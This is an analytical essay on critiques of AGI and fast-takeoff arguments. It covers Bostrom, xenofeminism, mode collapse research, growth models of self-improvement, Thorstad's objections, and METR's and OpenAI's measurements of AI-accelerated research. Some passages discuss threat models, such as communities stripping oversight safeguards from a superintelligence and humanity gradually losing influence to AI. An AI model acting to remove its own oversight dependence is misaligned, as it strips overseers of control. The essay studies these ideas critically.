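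Losing paid work is the easier problem, since many people with private incomes or pensions live well without it. Bostrom then considers a world in which nobody has a practical reason to do anything. Much of what people now do in their free time would lose its point, along with their jobs. A drug could keep them fit without exercise, a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains without study, and a robot might look after their children better than they do.

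Bostrom thinks several things could still make such a life worth living. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Some purposes would also survive because they depend on other people. For example, a bride may want her father to play the piano at her wedding, and a better pianist, human or not, could not replace him.

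*Deep Utopia* answers Levitas's ontological question more fully than most critics of AGI have. Bostrom sets aside her architectural question by assuming that the world is already well governed. A philosopher may do that to isolate a problem, just as a physicist may ignore friction. But the assumption would become a fault if somebody used the book to argue for reaching AGI quickly, because that argument would depend on good government, and the book does not show how to get it. The critics' charge fails against *Deep Utopia* on work, but it correctly identifies a gap on ownership and rule, which Bostrom left on purpose.

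## What do the critics propose instead?

Critics who want a different future for AI need to explain who would build it, who would pay for it and what could go wrong, whereas Bostrom could assume good government in *Deep Utopia*. Most of their proposals give little detail about funding or institutions, and the critics disagree about whether an alternative should be large or small.

### Xenofeminism

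The *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2015), which the journal Glass Bead reprints in full, argues for large-scale change. Its six authors, writing as Laboria Cuboniks, want feminists to take over existing technologies and use them to "re-engineer the world". "Xeno" comes from the Greek for strange or foreign. The manifesto ends with the line "If nature is unjust, change nature!" They reject appeals to nature because people have long used them to tell women, queer people and trans people to accept the lives they have.

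The collective disagrees with critics who want to keep projects small. They argue that slowing down and scaling back is "available only to the few", and that a community that withdraws from capitalism leaves it intact for everyone else. They also list "the non-scaleable" among the things they want to tear down. Tsing, who traced scalability to the sugar plantation, would ask which relationships a project has to break to grow. The collective could reply that keeping a remedy in one village also harms the people elsewhere who need it.

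Their most concrete proposal is free and open-source medicine. It would build on abortion clinics that work remotely, 3D printing of drugs, and online forums where people share advice about taking hormones. Online black-market pharmacies had already weakened official control over hormones, but the authors don't consider it a victory to replace bureaucrats with a market. They want a shared platform that anyone may copy and change, like those of open-source software.

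Patients, programmers and sympathetic doctors could do much of this work, but making hormones takes more resources than sharing software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas every batch of a hormone needs ingredients, equipment and a purity test. Programmers can fix a mistake in software with an update, but a wrong dose may hurt someone before anyone can correct it. The critics want to avoid endangering lives, so they would need laboratories and inspectors, much like the institutions they hope to bypass.

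The manifesto does not discuss AGI, but one can infer from it that xenofeminists would rather take over the largest models than have a village train its own. They would need control of chips, electricity and skilled staff, which they hope to gain through "seeping, directed subsumption", a gradual takeover from within, rather than a revolution. They don't explain why the present owners would allow this. The manifesto denies that xenofeminism is a recipe, which is fair for a manifesto, but nobody can judge whether the approach would work until somebody writes out the steps.

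### Goh's objection

In *Appropriating the Alien*, the artist and researcher Goh (2019) recalls the manifesto's launch in Berlin, where someone in the audience asked how the name related to xenophobia. The collective answered that some of them were queer, some trans and some mothers, and that all were white and from the Global North.

Goh mainly criticises the manifesto's universalism, its aim of a politics that serves every human being. The manifesto calls for building this universal "from the bottom up" and warns against Eurocentric universalism, which mistakes the male for the sexless and the white for the raceless. Goh thinks a warning is not enough. European thinkers developed their ideals of reason and humanity while European states were colonising and enslaving people whom they did not treat as fully human. Goh thinks a universalism that doesn't reckon with this history will keep treating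 European standards as universal.

For example, the collective writes "We are all alienated." It treats being an outsider as a shared condition and a route to freedom, but a refugee suffers far more from it than an artist does. Goh quotes the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who said of the Negritude movement, "Our struggle was a struggle against alienation."

The objection has practical consequences for open-source medicine. Suppose ten volunteers in Berlin write a free guide to hormone treatment. Anyone may suggest changes, but the volunteers decide which to accept, and they assume that every reader can get a blood test. A clinic without a laboratory can write its own version, but at its own expense. Although the guide is open to everyone, it works best for people who live like the volunteers. The project could fix this by giving staff from several countries a vote on changes, so the objection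 is a reason to reform the project rather than abandon it. Goh also thinks a better xenofeminism is possible. One starting point might be collective member Helen Hester's idea of "xeno-hospitality", which extends kinship beyond the traditional family.

Some of Goh's other charges are weaker. Goh connects xenofeminism with Nick Land, a British philosopher who was fascinated by the singularity, liked the prefix "xeno" and later moved to the far right. That is a reason to look for shared assumptions, but the prefix alone doesn't show that there are any. Goh also argues that the collective glosses over labour. The manifesto mentions badly paid electronics workers and Ghanaian villages full of electronic waste, and it calls for an end to such conditions. But it doesn't explain who would then make the devices, so Goh is right that it lacks a plan.

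### Many small singularities

Madson accepts Goh's criticism and proposes the "xngularity", a smaller alternative made up of many local technological futures instead of a single worldwide one. Madson calls these futures "lo-fi", after cheap recordings with audible noise and distortion. Lo-fi technologies would be imperfect, unfinished and adapted to local customs.

Madson's best precedent is the Chinese *shanzhai* phone. Manufacturers began by imitating famous brands and then added features customers wanted, such as a camera app that detects counterfeit banknotes. Many of the phones used open-source software, and owners could repair and upgrade them cheaply. Madson also mentions Cybersyn, a project of the early 1970s in which Chile's socialist government used a telex network and a central computer to help manage the factories it had nationalised. Cybersyn fits less well because it depended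 on a state, and it ended when the army overthrew the government in 1973.

In Madson's proposal, Black programmers, free-software activists, feminist engineers, socialist hackers and progressive entrepreneurs would build the xngularity. They would replace corporate and state systems with local networks, one place at a time, while lawmakers set safety standards. Madson does not explain who would pay them or where they would get the computing power.

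Madson wants superintelligence to depend on people for oversight and companionship, and to follow an open-source ethos. These aims conflict, because anyone who can change the software can remove the dependence. Suppose 1,000 communities each run their own superintelligence, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of removing that safeguard. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one community does so within a year is 63%. How much this matters depends on whether the other 999 could contain the altered system. A single owner isn't clearly safer, since nobody else would have a comparable machine if that owner removed the safeguard.

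Madson also calls superintelligent machines "forthcoming, inevitable", the kind of claim critics object to when a chief executive makes it. The essay is not fatalistic, because it treats the machines' arrival as settled but leaves their character open. But if the machines are coming anyway, the local networks must be ready before they arrive, and replacing companies one town at a time could take decades. The xngularity also has to be both "weak and diffuse" and "nearly-infinitely powerful". Madson admits that this is "another sort of fiction" and that it implies "an extraordinary balancing act". This fiction can help people decide what they want, but it gives them no reason to think they can get it.

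### Why models repeat themselves

The independent researcher Rios-Sialer (2025) expresses a similar wish for variety mathematically, as a new objective for AI safety. *Xenoreproduction*, which takes its name from Hester's work, proposes that models should recover and explore patterns that are rare or hard to detect in their training data, including traces of people whom most records leave out.

The proposal is a response to mode collapse, in which a model overproduces the most common patterns in its data and loses the rarer ones. If 10% of the nurses in its training stories are men, a faithful model would write about 10% of its nurses as men, but a collapsed model might write almost no male nurses. Models also overuse certain character names. Google's Gemma often names characters "Elara", according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

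Part of the cause is preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a model trained this way gives the majority's answer at a rate far above the majority's share of the population. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Under the standard formula, the trained model's odds of giving A are (60/40)^(1/β), where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If β is 0.1, a common value, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

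It is less clear how widespread the problem is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that larger models can be less varied than smaller ones, which gives some support to people who favour small local models. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied, and that further training can correct both too much and too little variety. Narrow output is not always a fault, because a user should want the same answer each time if that answer is correct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding that after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, drew answers that all meant the same thing.

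### How Xenoreproduction works

The method starts with a list of features, which Rios-Sialer calls structures. Each possible output *y* gets a score from 0 to 1 on each feature. The "core" is the model's average output, with each output weighted by its probability:

core = Σ *p*(*y*) × score(*y*)

An output's deviance is the distance between its scores and the core. The 2025 paper allows various measures of distance. Its 2026 successor takes the difference on each feature, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root.

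Suppose a model can write only three stories about life at home:

| Story | Probability | Married couple | Friends sharing a home | Insults foreigners | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple put their children to bed | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Two widows share a house | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| A man rants about foreigners | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |

The core is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The widows' story differs from it by −0.90, 0.92 and −0.02, which gives a deviance of 0.74. The rant is slightly further from the core, so a reward for deviance alone would favour the rant.

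Xenoreproduction combines several weighted objectives. One moves the new core away from the old one. Another rewards outputs that differ from the new core, so that the model doesn't swap one norm for another. A third makes rare features more visible by multiplying each feature's score in the new core by exp(−β × its score in the old core), where β now controls how strongly the formula favours rarity. With β at 5, the multiplier is 0.01 for married couples, 0.67 for friends and 0.90 for insults. Other objectives reward desirable features, penalise harmful ones and keep the new model fairly close to the old one.

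Now suppose an engineer takes 0.30 of probability from the married couple and gives it to one of the other stories. The visibility score is 0.28 if the widows get it and 0.35 if the rant does, so the rant scores higher on this objective too. The penalty for harm can reverse that order. If the engineer subtracts the new core's score for insults at full weight, the widows score 0.26 and the rant 0.03. At a fifth of that weight, the rant is slightly ahead again, and the two tie at a weight of about 0.23. The full method first puts the objectives on a common scale, which would change these figures, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

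The list of features matters just as much. If it leaves out "insults foreigners", the rant scores zero on every feature, so the penalty has no effect on it. The deviances also change, to 0.91 for the widows and 0.64 for the rant. Rios-Sialer acknowledges that rare outputs can be bad, and gives the example of violent misogynist extremism. Someone has to judge what is harmful before the formulas can take harm into account. The formulas also use a feature's rarity as a sign that it belongs to people at the margins, but stories about stamp collectors, who aren't marginalised, may be just as rare.

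The 2025 version also has a technical flaw. Its diversity objective adds up the distances of all possible outputs without weighting them by probability, so a page of gibberish that the model would almost never write counts as much as an ordinary story. The 2026 successor fixes this by using a probability-weighted average.

### Measuring a default

*Xenoreproduction* offers a formalism but no experiment. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) added an experiment that measures how narrow a model's output is. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 201 short love stories about a nurse under each of five conditions, and three other models scored the stories. With no hint about the nurse's sex, the average score was 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse and zero for a same-sex couple.

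In another condition, each story had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The score for a male nurse rose to 0.87 and the score for a same-sex couple rose to 0.20. With "her partner" instead, the same-sex score was 0.01. The model therefore associated male nurses, but not female ones, with same-sex relationships. In some of the "his partner" stories, it introduced a man as the main character and made the nurse a woman he loved.

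This is good evidence that one small, now old model had a narrow default on one prompt, but it does not test whether Xenoreproduction would widen that default. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* introduces and tests a rival method, a change to preference training that lets engineers control variety separately from closeness to the starting model. The change made chat answers more varied without lowering their quality, and it helped models solve hard mathematics problems when they had several attempts. The method needs no list of features, but without one it cannot favour the widows over the rant.

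Rios-Sialer concedes that the choice of features is "always opinionated" and wants the affected communities to help make it. Some of them may refuse, because people who face persecution can be safer when a model knows little about them. The same formulas could help a censor, who would only have to reverse the sign of an objective to find rare outputs and suppress them. A community with its own model could settle these questions for itself, but a company with a billion users would have to choose for people who disagree.

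### A conversation with two copies of oneself

In *Undoing Gracia*, Turtle, Giaccardi and Bendor (2025) tried to get unusual behaviour from a model by changing the conversation rather than its training. Turtle, a queer design researcher, worked with the programmer Błażej Kotowski to build Gracia, a simulated world based partly on Turtle's memories of La Guajira in Colombia. Two AI agents in this world, Lex and Tortugi, were each a variation on Turtle, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated what they said and did.

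The program rated each agent's memories for importance. When an agent had built up enough important ones, the program had the model reflect on them and revise the agent's character. Turtle talked to the agents every day for four weeks, while 100 years passed in the simulation and its log grew to 262,596 words. A conversation with Lex about lava samples led the program to create a new place, the Volcanic Sample Collector. Tortugi began as an altruistic creature and ended as a being that could manipulate time.

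Turtle also fed the agents lines from queer theory and other radical texts to see whether their values would change. Lex stayed relentlessly positive, an attitude Turtle calls "homogenized optimism". When Turtle pushed for a break with the world they had made, Lex always preferred to repair it.

Turtle and colleagues concede that their main limitation was relying on existing language models, which tend to reproduce dominant values and conventional stories. They argue that a determined user can still subvert these defaults. One run cannot establish that, because the program was built to change characters and invent places, and it might have produced equally strange results without any queer theory. Running the world many times, with and without the radical texts, would show what the texts contributed, especially if the people judging the logs did not know which runs had used them.

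The experiment is more informative about its human participant. Turtle at first identified with Tortugi, who cared about community work, but drifted towards Lex and abstract talk about chaos theory and the end of the world. By the end, Turtle felt unable to tell who was changing whom. A researcher trying to blur the boundary between self and machine may welcome this, but it could harm a user who isn't. The project also didn't change GPT-3.5 for anyone else.

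### Local projects and very large investments

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But if 1,000 communities each budgeted $1 million for a local model, the total would equal less than half a day of the four companies' spending.

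Big tech companies have already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure (Morales, 2026). A finished data centre costs much less to run than it did to build, so its owner has a reason to cut prices rather than let it stand idle. A local project may therefore also have to compete with a service sold below its full cost.

Local projects don't have to match that spending to have an effect. Artists can withhold their drawings, and towns can refuse to provide land. A company may copy a good method for making models more varied, although it would then choose the features itself. A hospital that could switch to its own model could bargain more effectively over price and privacy, even if it never switched.

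That bargaining power depends on whether the hospital's model is good enough for the work. A small model may be enough to sort appointment letters, but if only the largest models can help with a difficult diagnosis, the hospital has to accept the company's terms or do without. Local projects could take on more of the work as small models improve, but improvements to large models would keep creating new work that only the companies can do. None of the proposals shows which effect will be stronger, so it is unclear whether local projects can change an industry organised around investments of this size.

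## Do the critiques weaken the argument for a fast takeoff?

Local alternatives would take years to build, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time. People who expect one think AI will soon do the research that improves AI, and its abilities will then rise too quickly for laws, unions or rival projects to keep up. Critics answer that chips, money and institutions limit the pace, however capable the machines become. Some of these limits would prevent a fast takeoff, but others would only postpone it.

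### The argument in premises

Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI that is about as good as they are at designing AI.
2. Someone will extend the same methods and build AI that is better at it than any person.
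3. Each improved designer can produce a successor that is better by at least the same proportion.
4. The successors arrive quickly, and the improvement continues for many generations.

If all of this is true, machines will soon be far more intelligent than people. Chalmers had in mind a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers called the claim about equal proportions the proportionality thesis, and a fast takeoff depends on it more than on anything else. He also qualified his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", which include disasters, people who don't want to build such machines, and people who stop others from building them. His version therefore allows that political action could prevent the singularity, which Vinge claimed nobody could do.

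### A model of the growth

A single equation is enough to show how much depends on the proportionality thesis:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*p*

Here *I* is how good AI is at designing AI, *t* is time and *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability affects the rate of improvement. If *p* is 1, a designer that is twice as good improves AI twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, and if it is above 1, each takes less time. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1.

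| *p* | Time for the first doubling | Time for the second doubling | *I* at time 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 400 |

With *p* at 1.5, *I* becomes infinite at time 2. No real machine could do that, so the equation would stop applying before then. The model is only an illustration, and its result depends on *p* and *k*, which nobody knows. The unit of time could be a month or a decade. Even exponential growth can be slow, as Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

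The first doublings take similar times in all three cases, so it is hard to estimate *p* from early progress. The second doublings are easier to tell apart.

When *p* is above 1 in this model, *I* becomes infinite at time 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)), so halving *k* delays that point from 2 to 4 but doesn't remove it. A tax on chips might cause this kind of delay. A waiting time that applies to every generation would limit growth much more. If each new model is at most twice as good as the last and needs at least three months for building, testing and approval, ability can rise no more than 16-fold in a year, whatever the value of *p*.

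### Where social facts enter

The constant *k* in the equation depends in large part on people's decisions. Spending is the easiest part to measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Over ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion, with spending alone contributing a factor of nearly 10,000.

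That spending has depended partly on investors' belief in AGI, so a story about the future can raise *k*. But it also depends increasingly on customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue pays for more compute, which makes better products. As customers pay for a larger share of the spending, its growth depends less on belief in a singularity.

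The speed of a takeoff also depends on chips, organisation and permission. Companies need years to build a chip factory or a power station, and a laboratory's managers decide whether an AI's proposed experiment runs at once or waits for a person to review it. Voters in Ohio and elsewhere have refused data centres, and companies may also ask for limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that OpenAI described its faster research.

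The remaining social fact is the choice of what to measure, because *I* has no natural unit. Suppose we follow Altman and measure intelligence as the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If resources grow tenfold a year, this measure rises by one point a year, which looks like steady progress, while measuring the resources themselves would make the same machines look like an explosion. A claim that intelligence is "accelerating" therefore means little until the speaker names a measure and explains why equal steps on it are equally important.

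### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumptions about growth. His objections are of different kinds and would affect the model in different ways.

| Objection | Kind | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | About evidence | Makes a high *p* unlikely from the start |
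| Good ideas become harder to find | Technical | Lowers *p* |
| One bottleneck can slow the whole process | Technical and social | Limits the speed |
| Resources and physical laws impose limits | Mostly technical, though capital is social | Ends growth at some level |
| Ability grows more slowly than computing power | Technical, but depends on the measure | Lowers *p* |

The demand for strong evidence is reasonable, given what some versions of the argument predict. In one of Bostrom's models, people supply a steady amount of design effort, the machine adds effort in proportion to its ability, and improvements get easier as ability rises. Ability then doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18 months.

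Thorstad compares such models with a forecast of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little more than eight billion. Thorstad uses the example to show that rapid growth often slows. The example also supports the social critics, because growth slowed mainly when people chose to have smaller families, not when they ran out of food or space.

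Thorstad has good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort 18-fold. Bostrom had used Moore's law to argue that improvements get easier, but he assumed that research effort stayed roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that it did not.

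But correcting this mistake changes the conclusion less than Thorstad thinks. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more effort than the one before. Companies had to hire more people to supply that effort, whereas AI researchers run on chips, so more computing capacity could increase the effort they supply. If each doubling of capacity raised their total effort by more than 14%, effort would grow faster than the difficulty and progress would speed up. If effort rose in proportion to capacity, *p* would be about 1.8, compared with 2 on Bostrom's assumption (*p* = 2 − log 18 / log 3,000,000, because 21.5 doublings multiply the number of transistors by about three million).

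This calculation shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. They would also have to outweigh the growth of the research workforce, which could for the first time grow as the AI it produces improves. The calculation doesn't show that AI research will follow the same pattern as chip-making. It counts only research effort, although a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and there is no comparably long record for AI algorithms.

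Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. A process can't finish before its slowest necessary part, so if AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets only ten times faster. Some of the bottlenecks Thorstad mentions are technical, such as parts of algorithms that programmers may be unable to speed up. Others are in mining, factories and energy, which involve permits, workers and investors, and the critics' social facts matter most here. But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which most institutions would experience as a fast takeoff.

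The physical limits on computing are real, but they don't establish when growth will stop. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. These limits rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects. They would rule out a fast takeoff only if they took effect before machines far surpassed people, and their existence doesn't show that they would.

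Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong point against treating hardware as a measure of intelligence. But the chess result partly reflects the Elo scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains points at a steady rate is therefore improving its odds exponentially.

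Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad also objects to this evidence because it is one case from the very start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer.

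These replies succeed against Chalmers and Bostrom's evidence, but the claim Thorstad rejects is a very strong one, that sustained growth will make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. AI that went from matching a good researcher to outperforming a whole laboratory within two years would not count as a singularity in his sense, but a government would still struggle to respond. Thorstad argues that if growth is slower than Bostrom expected, a single AI is less likely to dominate the world, because rivals have time to compete and people have time to learn.

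### A laboratory's view

Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. They expect friction to turn the growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite. But they say nobody knows at what point growth will slow, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They recommend tracking the friction and the degree of automation, which would take few resources and might greatly improve forecasts.

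Their report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and self-improvement. Good's argument relies only on self-improvement, so an objection to it leaves the other three routes open, though they might be slower.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a large change that doesn't require a takeoff. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, the cost of running today's AI will fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars in computing now would cost about $15,000 in eight years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect a series of upheavals instead of one. A critic who refutes the argument for a fast takeoff would therefore still need to address the effects of cheap machine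 labour.

### Did the singularity begin with the factory?

The name "industrialization" fits the history that Farrell and Shalizi give in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is a further stage of it. Industrial societies had to coordinate millions of strangers, and they used markets, bureaucracies and mass democracy to do it. These systems process far more information than any person could understand, and people have often talked about them as if they were creatures with plans of their own.

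Markets and bureaucracies work by simplifying. A price leaves out almost everything about how a product was made, and a census reduces a household to a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, and they stress that somebody gains from what it leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor so that the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grading system looked technical.

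On this view, a language model is a coarse summary of an enormous body of text, so it is a social technology like markets and government ministries, not a self-motivated agent.

The history in these critiques offers some evidence against a fast takeoff. Engineers used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools, an industrial version of Good's loop. This changed the world over several generations but caused no explosion, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee a high *p*. The same history shows that growth can speed up and stay faster for a very long time. People had to redesign the machine tools, though, whereas the argument for a takeoff concerns machines that take over the redesigning.

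Farrell and Shalizi's account of what AI can do has held up less well. They say that statistical models trade performance in rare situations for performance in common ones, and so struggle with anything new. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other recent feats, including translating half a million lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. These models can work over long periods and find things that nobody had written down.

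The essay's argument about bureaucracy is stronger. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Farrell and Shalizi point out that no calculation can settle such a choice, because the goals have no common unit and people disagree about them. A computer can't check whether the board struck the right balance the way it can check a proof. So an AI that does brilliant mathematics may be no better than a committee at running a ministry.

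A fast takeoff requires only that AI be good at AI research, much of which can be scored. It doesn't require machines with motives, because engineers can instruct a system to design its successor, and competition gives their company a reason to do so. Farrell and Shalizi would agree that a market can push people to act without having motives of its own. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress inside a laboratory, but more reason to expect that the results will reach hospitals, courts and ministries slowly and unevenly.

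### When people react first

Expecting a technological singularity may also lead people to disrupt society before any takeoff begins. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this disruption a "social singularity". It begins when people's reactions are strong enough to change how companies build or use AI, or how governments control it.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, developed the idea to criticize scenarios in which AI causes disaster gradually. Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, and that the public mostly remains passive. Another model,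 in which AI reaches the singularity by improving itself, explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

Jedlička lists several ways in which people might interrupt such a process:

- They act on what they believe, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.
- They organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as screenwriters did when they went on strike for rules on AI.
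- Early decisions become hard to reverse, as happened with the width of railway tracks.
- Countries differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may adopt AI at different speeds.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others resent systems that limit their freedom.

These could produce a bloc loyal to AI and a movement against it. Predicting the singularity could then lead people to prevent it.

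This is a fair criticism of any model in which nobody responds. In the growth equation, *k* could fall as machines become more alarming. But the historical examples give the criticism limited support because, as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect little resistance because they think AI would strengthen the security forces.

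The concept of a social singularity is also too loose to test. Jedlička says that it might stop AI or fail to stop it, and that its timing is hard to predict. If any large reaction to expected AGI counts, it may already have happened, because investors who committed to Stargate were responding to that expectation. Farrell and Shalizi report another such reaction. After Trump won his second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it did not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

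Speed is the hardest problem for this critique. Jedlička's mechanisms may take years or decades, so they can support an argument against gradual scenarios but not one against a fast takeoff. Opposition to a fast takeoff would have to form while the danger was still a prediction. That can happen, but the opponents would have to persuade people to give up products they like because of a danger they have not yet seen.

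### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until recently, both sides had to argue from chess programs, drugs and railways. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

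Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index that combines scores on many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

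METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace with AI's help and would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

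This is far better evidence than the story about Turing because it concerns the relevant relation in a relevant setting. It also weakens the view that talk of self-improvement is only a story for investors. A company might exaggerate its own progress, but METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to work in which people disagree about what counts as success. Opinion would be weaker evidence, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

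The choice of measure has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

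### What OpenAI measured

METR's estimate is about how fast models improve, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks mainly at the work of improving them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

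These figures describe the tasks people chose to give to agents, which may not be typical. If researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, the rise understates the improvement. The success rates may also overstate what agents can do, if researchers hold back work they expect agents to fail at. The Rundown AI adds that the success charts leave out uncertain outcomes. It also notes that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers had more computing power by then, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents.

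Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. To see why, suppose a project consists of ten tasks, and an agent has a 46% chance of succeeding at each, with no second attempts. It would finish the whole project without help about once in 2,400 tries. If its chance of success on each task rose to 95%, it would finish about 60% of the time. People could therefore remain necessary through years of steady progress and then become unnecessary for many projects within a short period, without any sudden change in the agent's ability.

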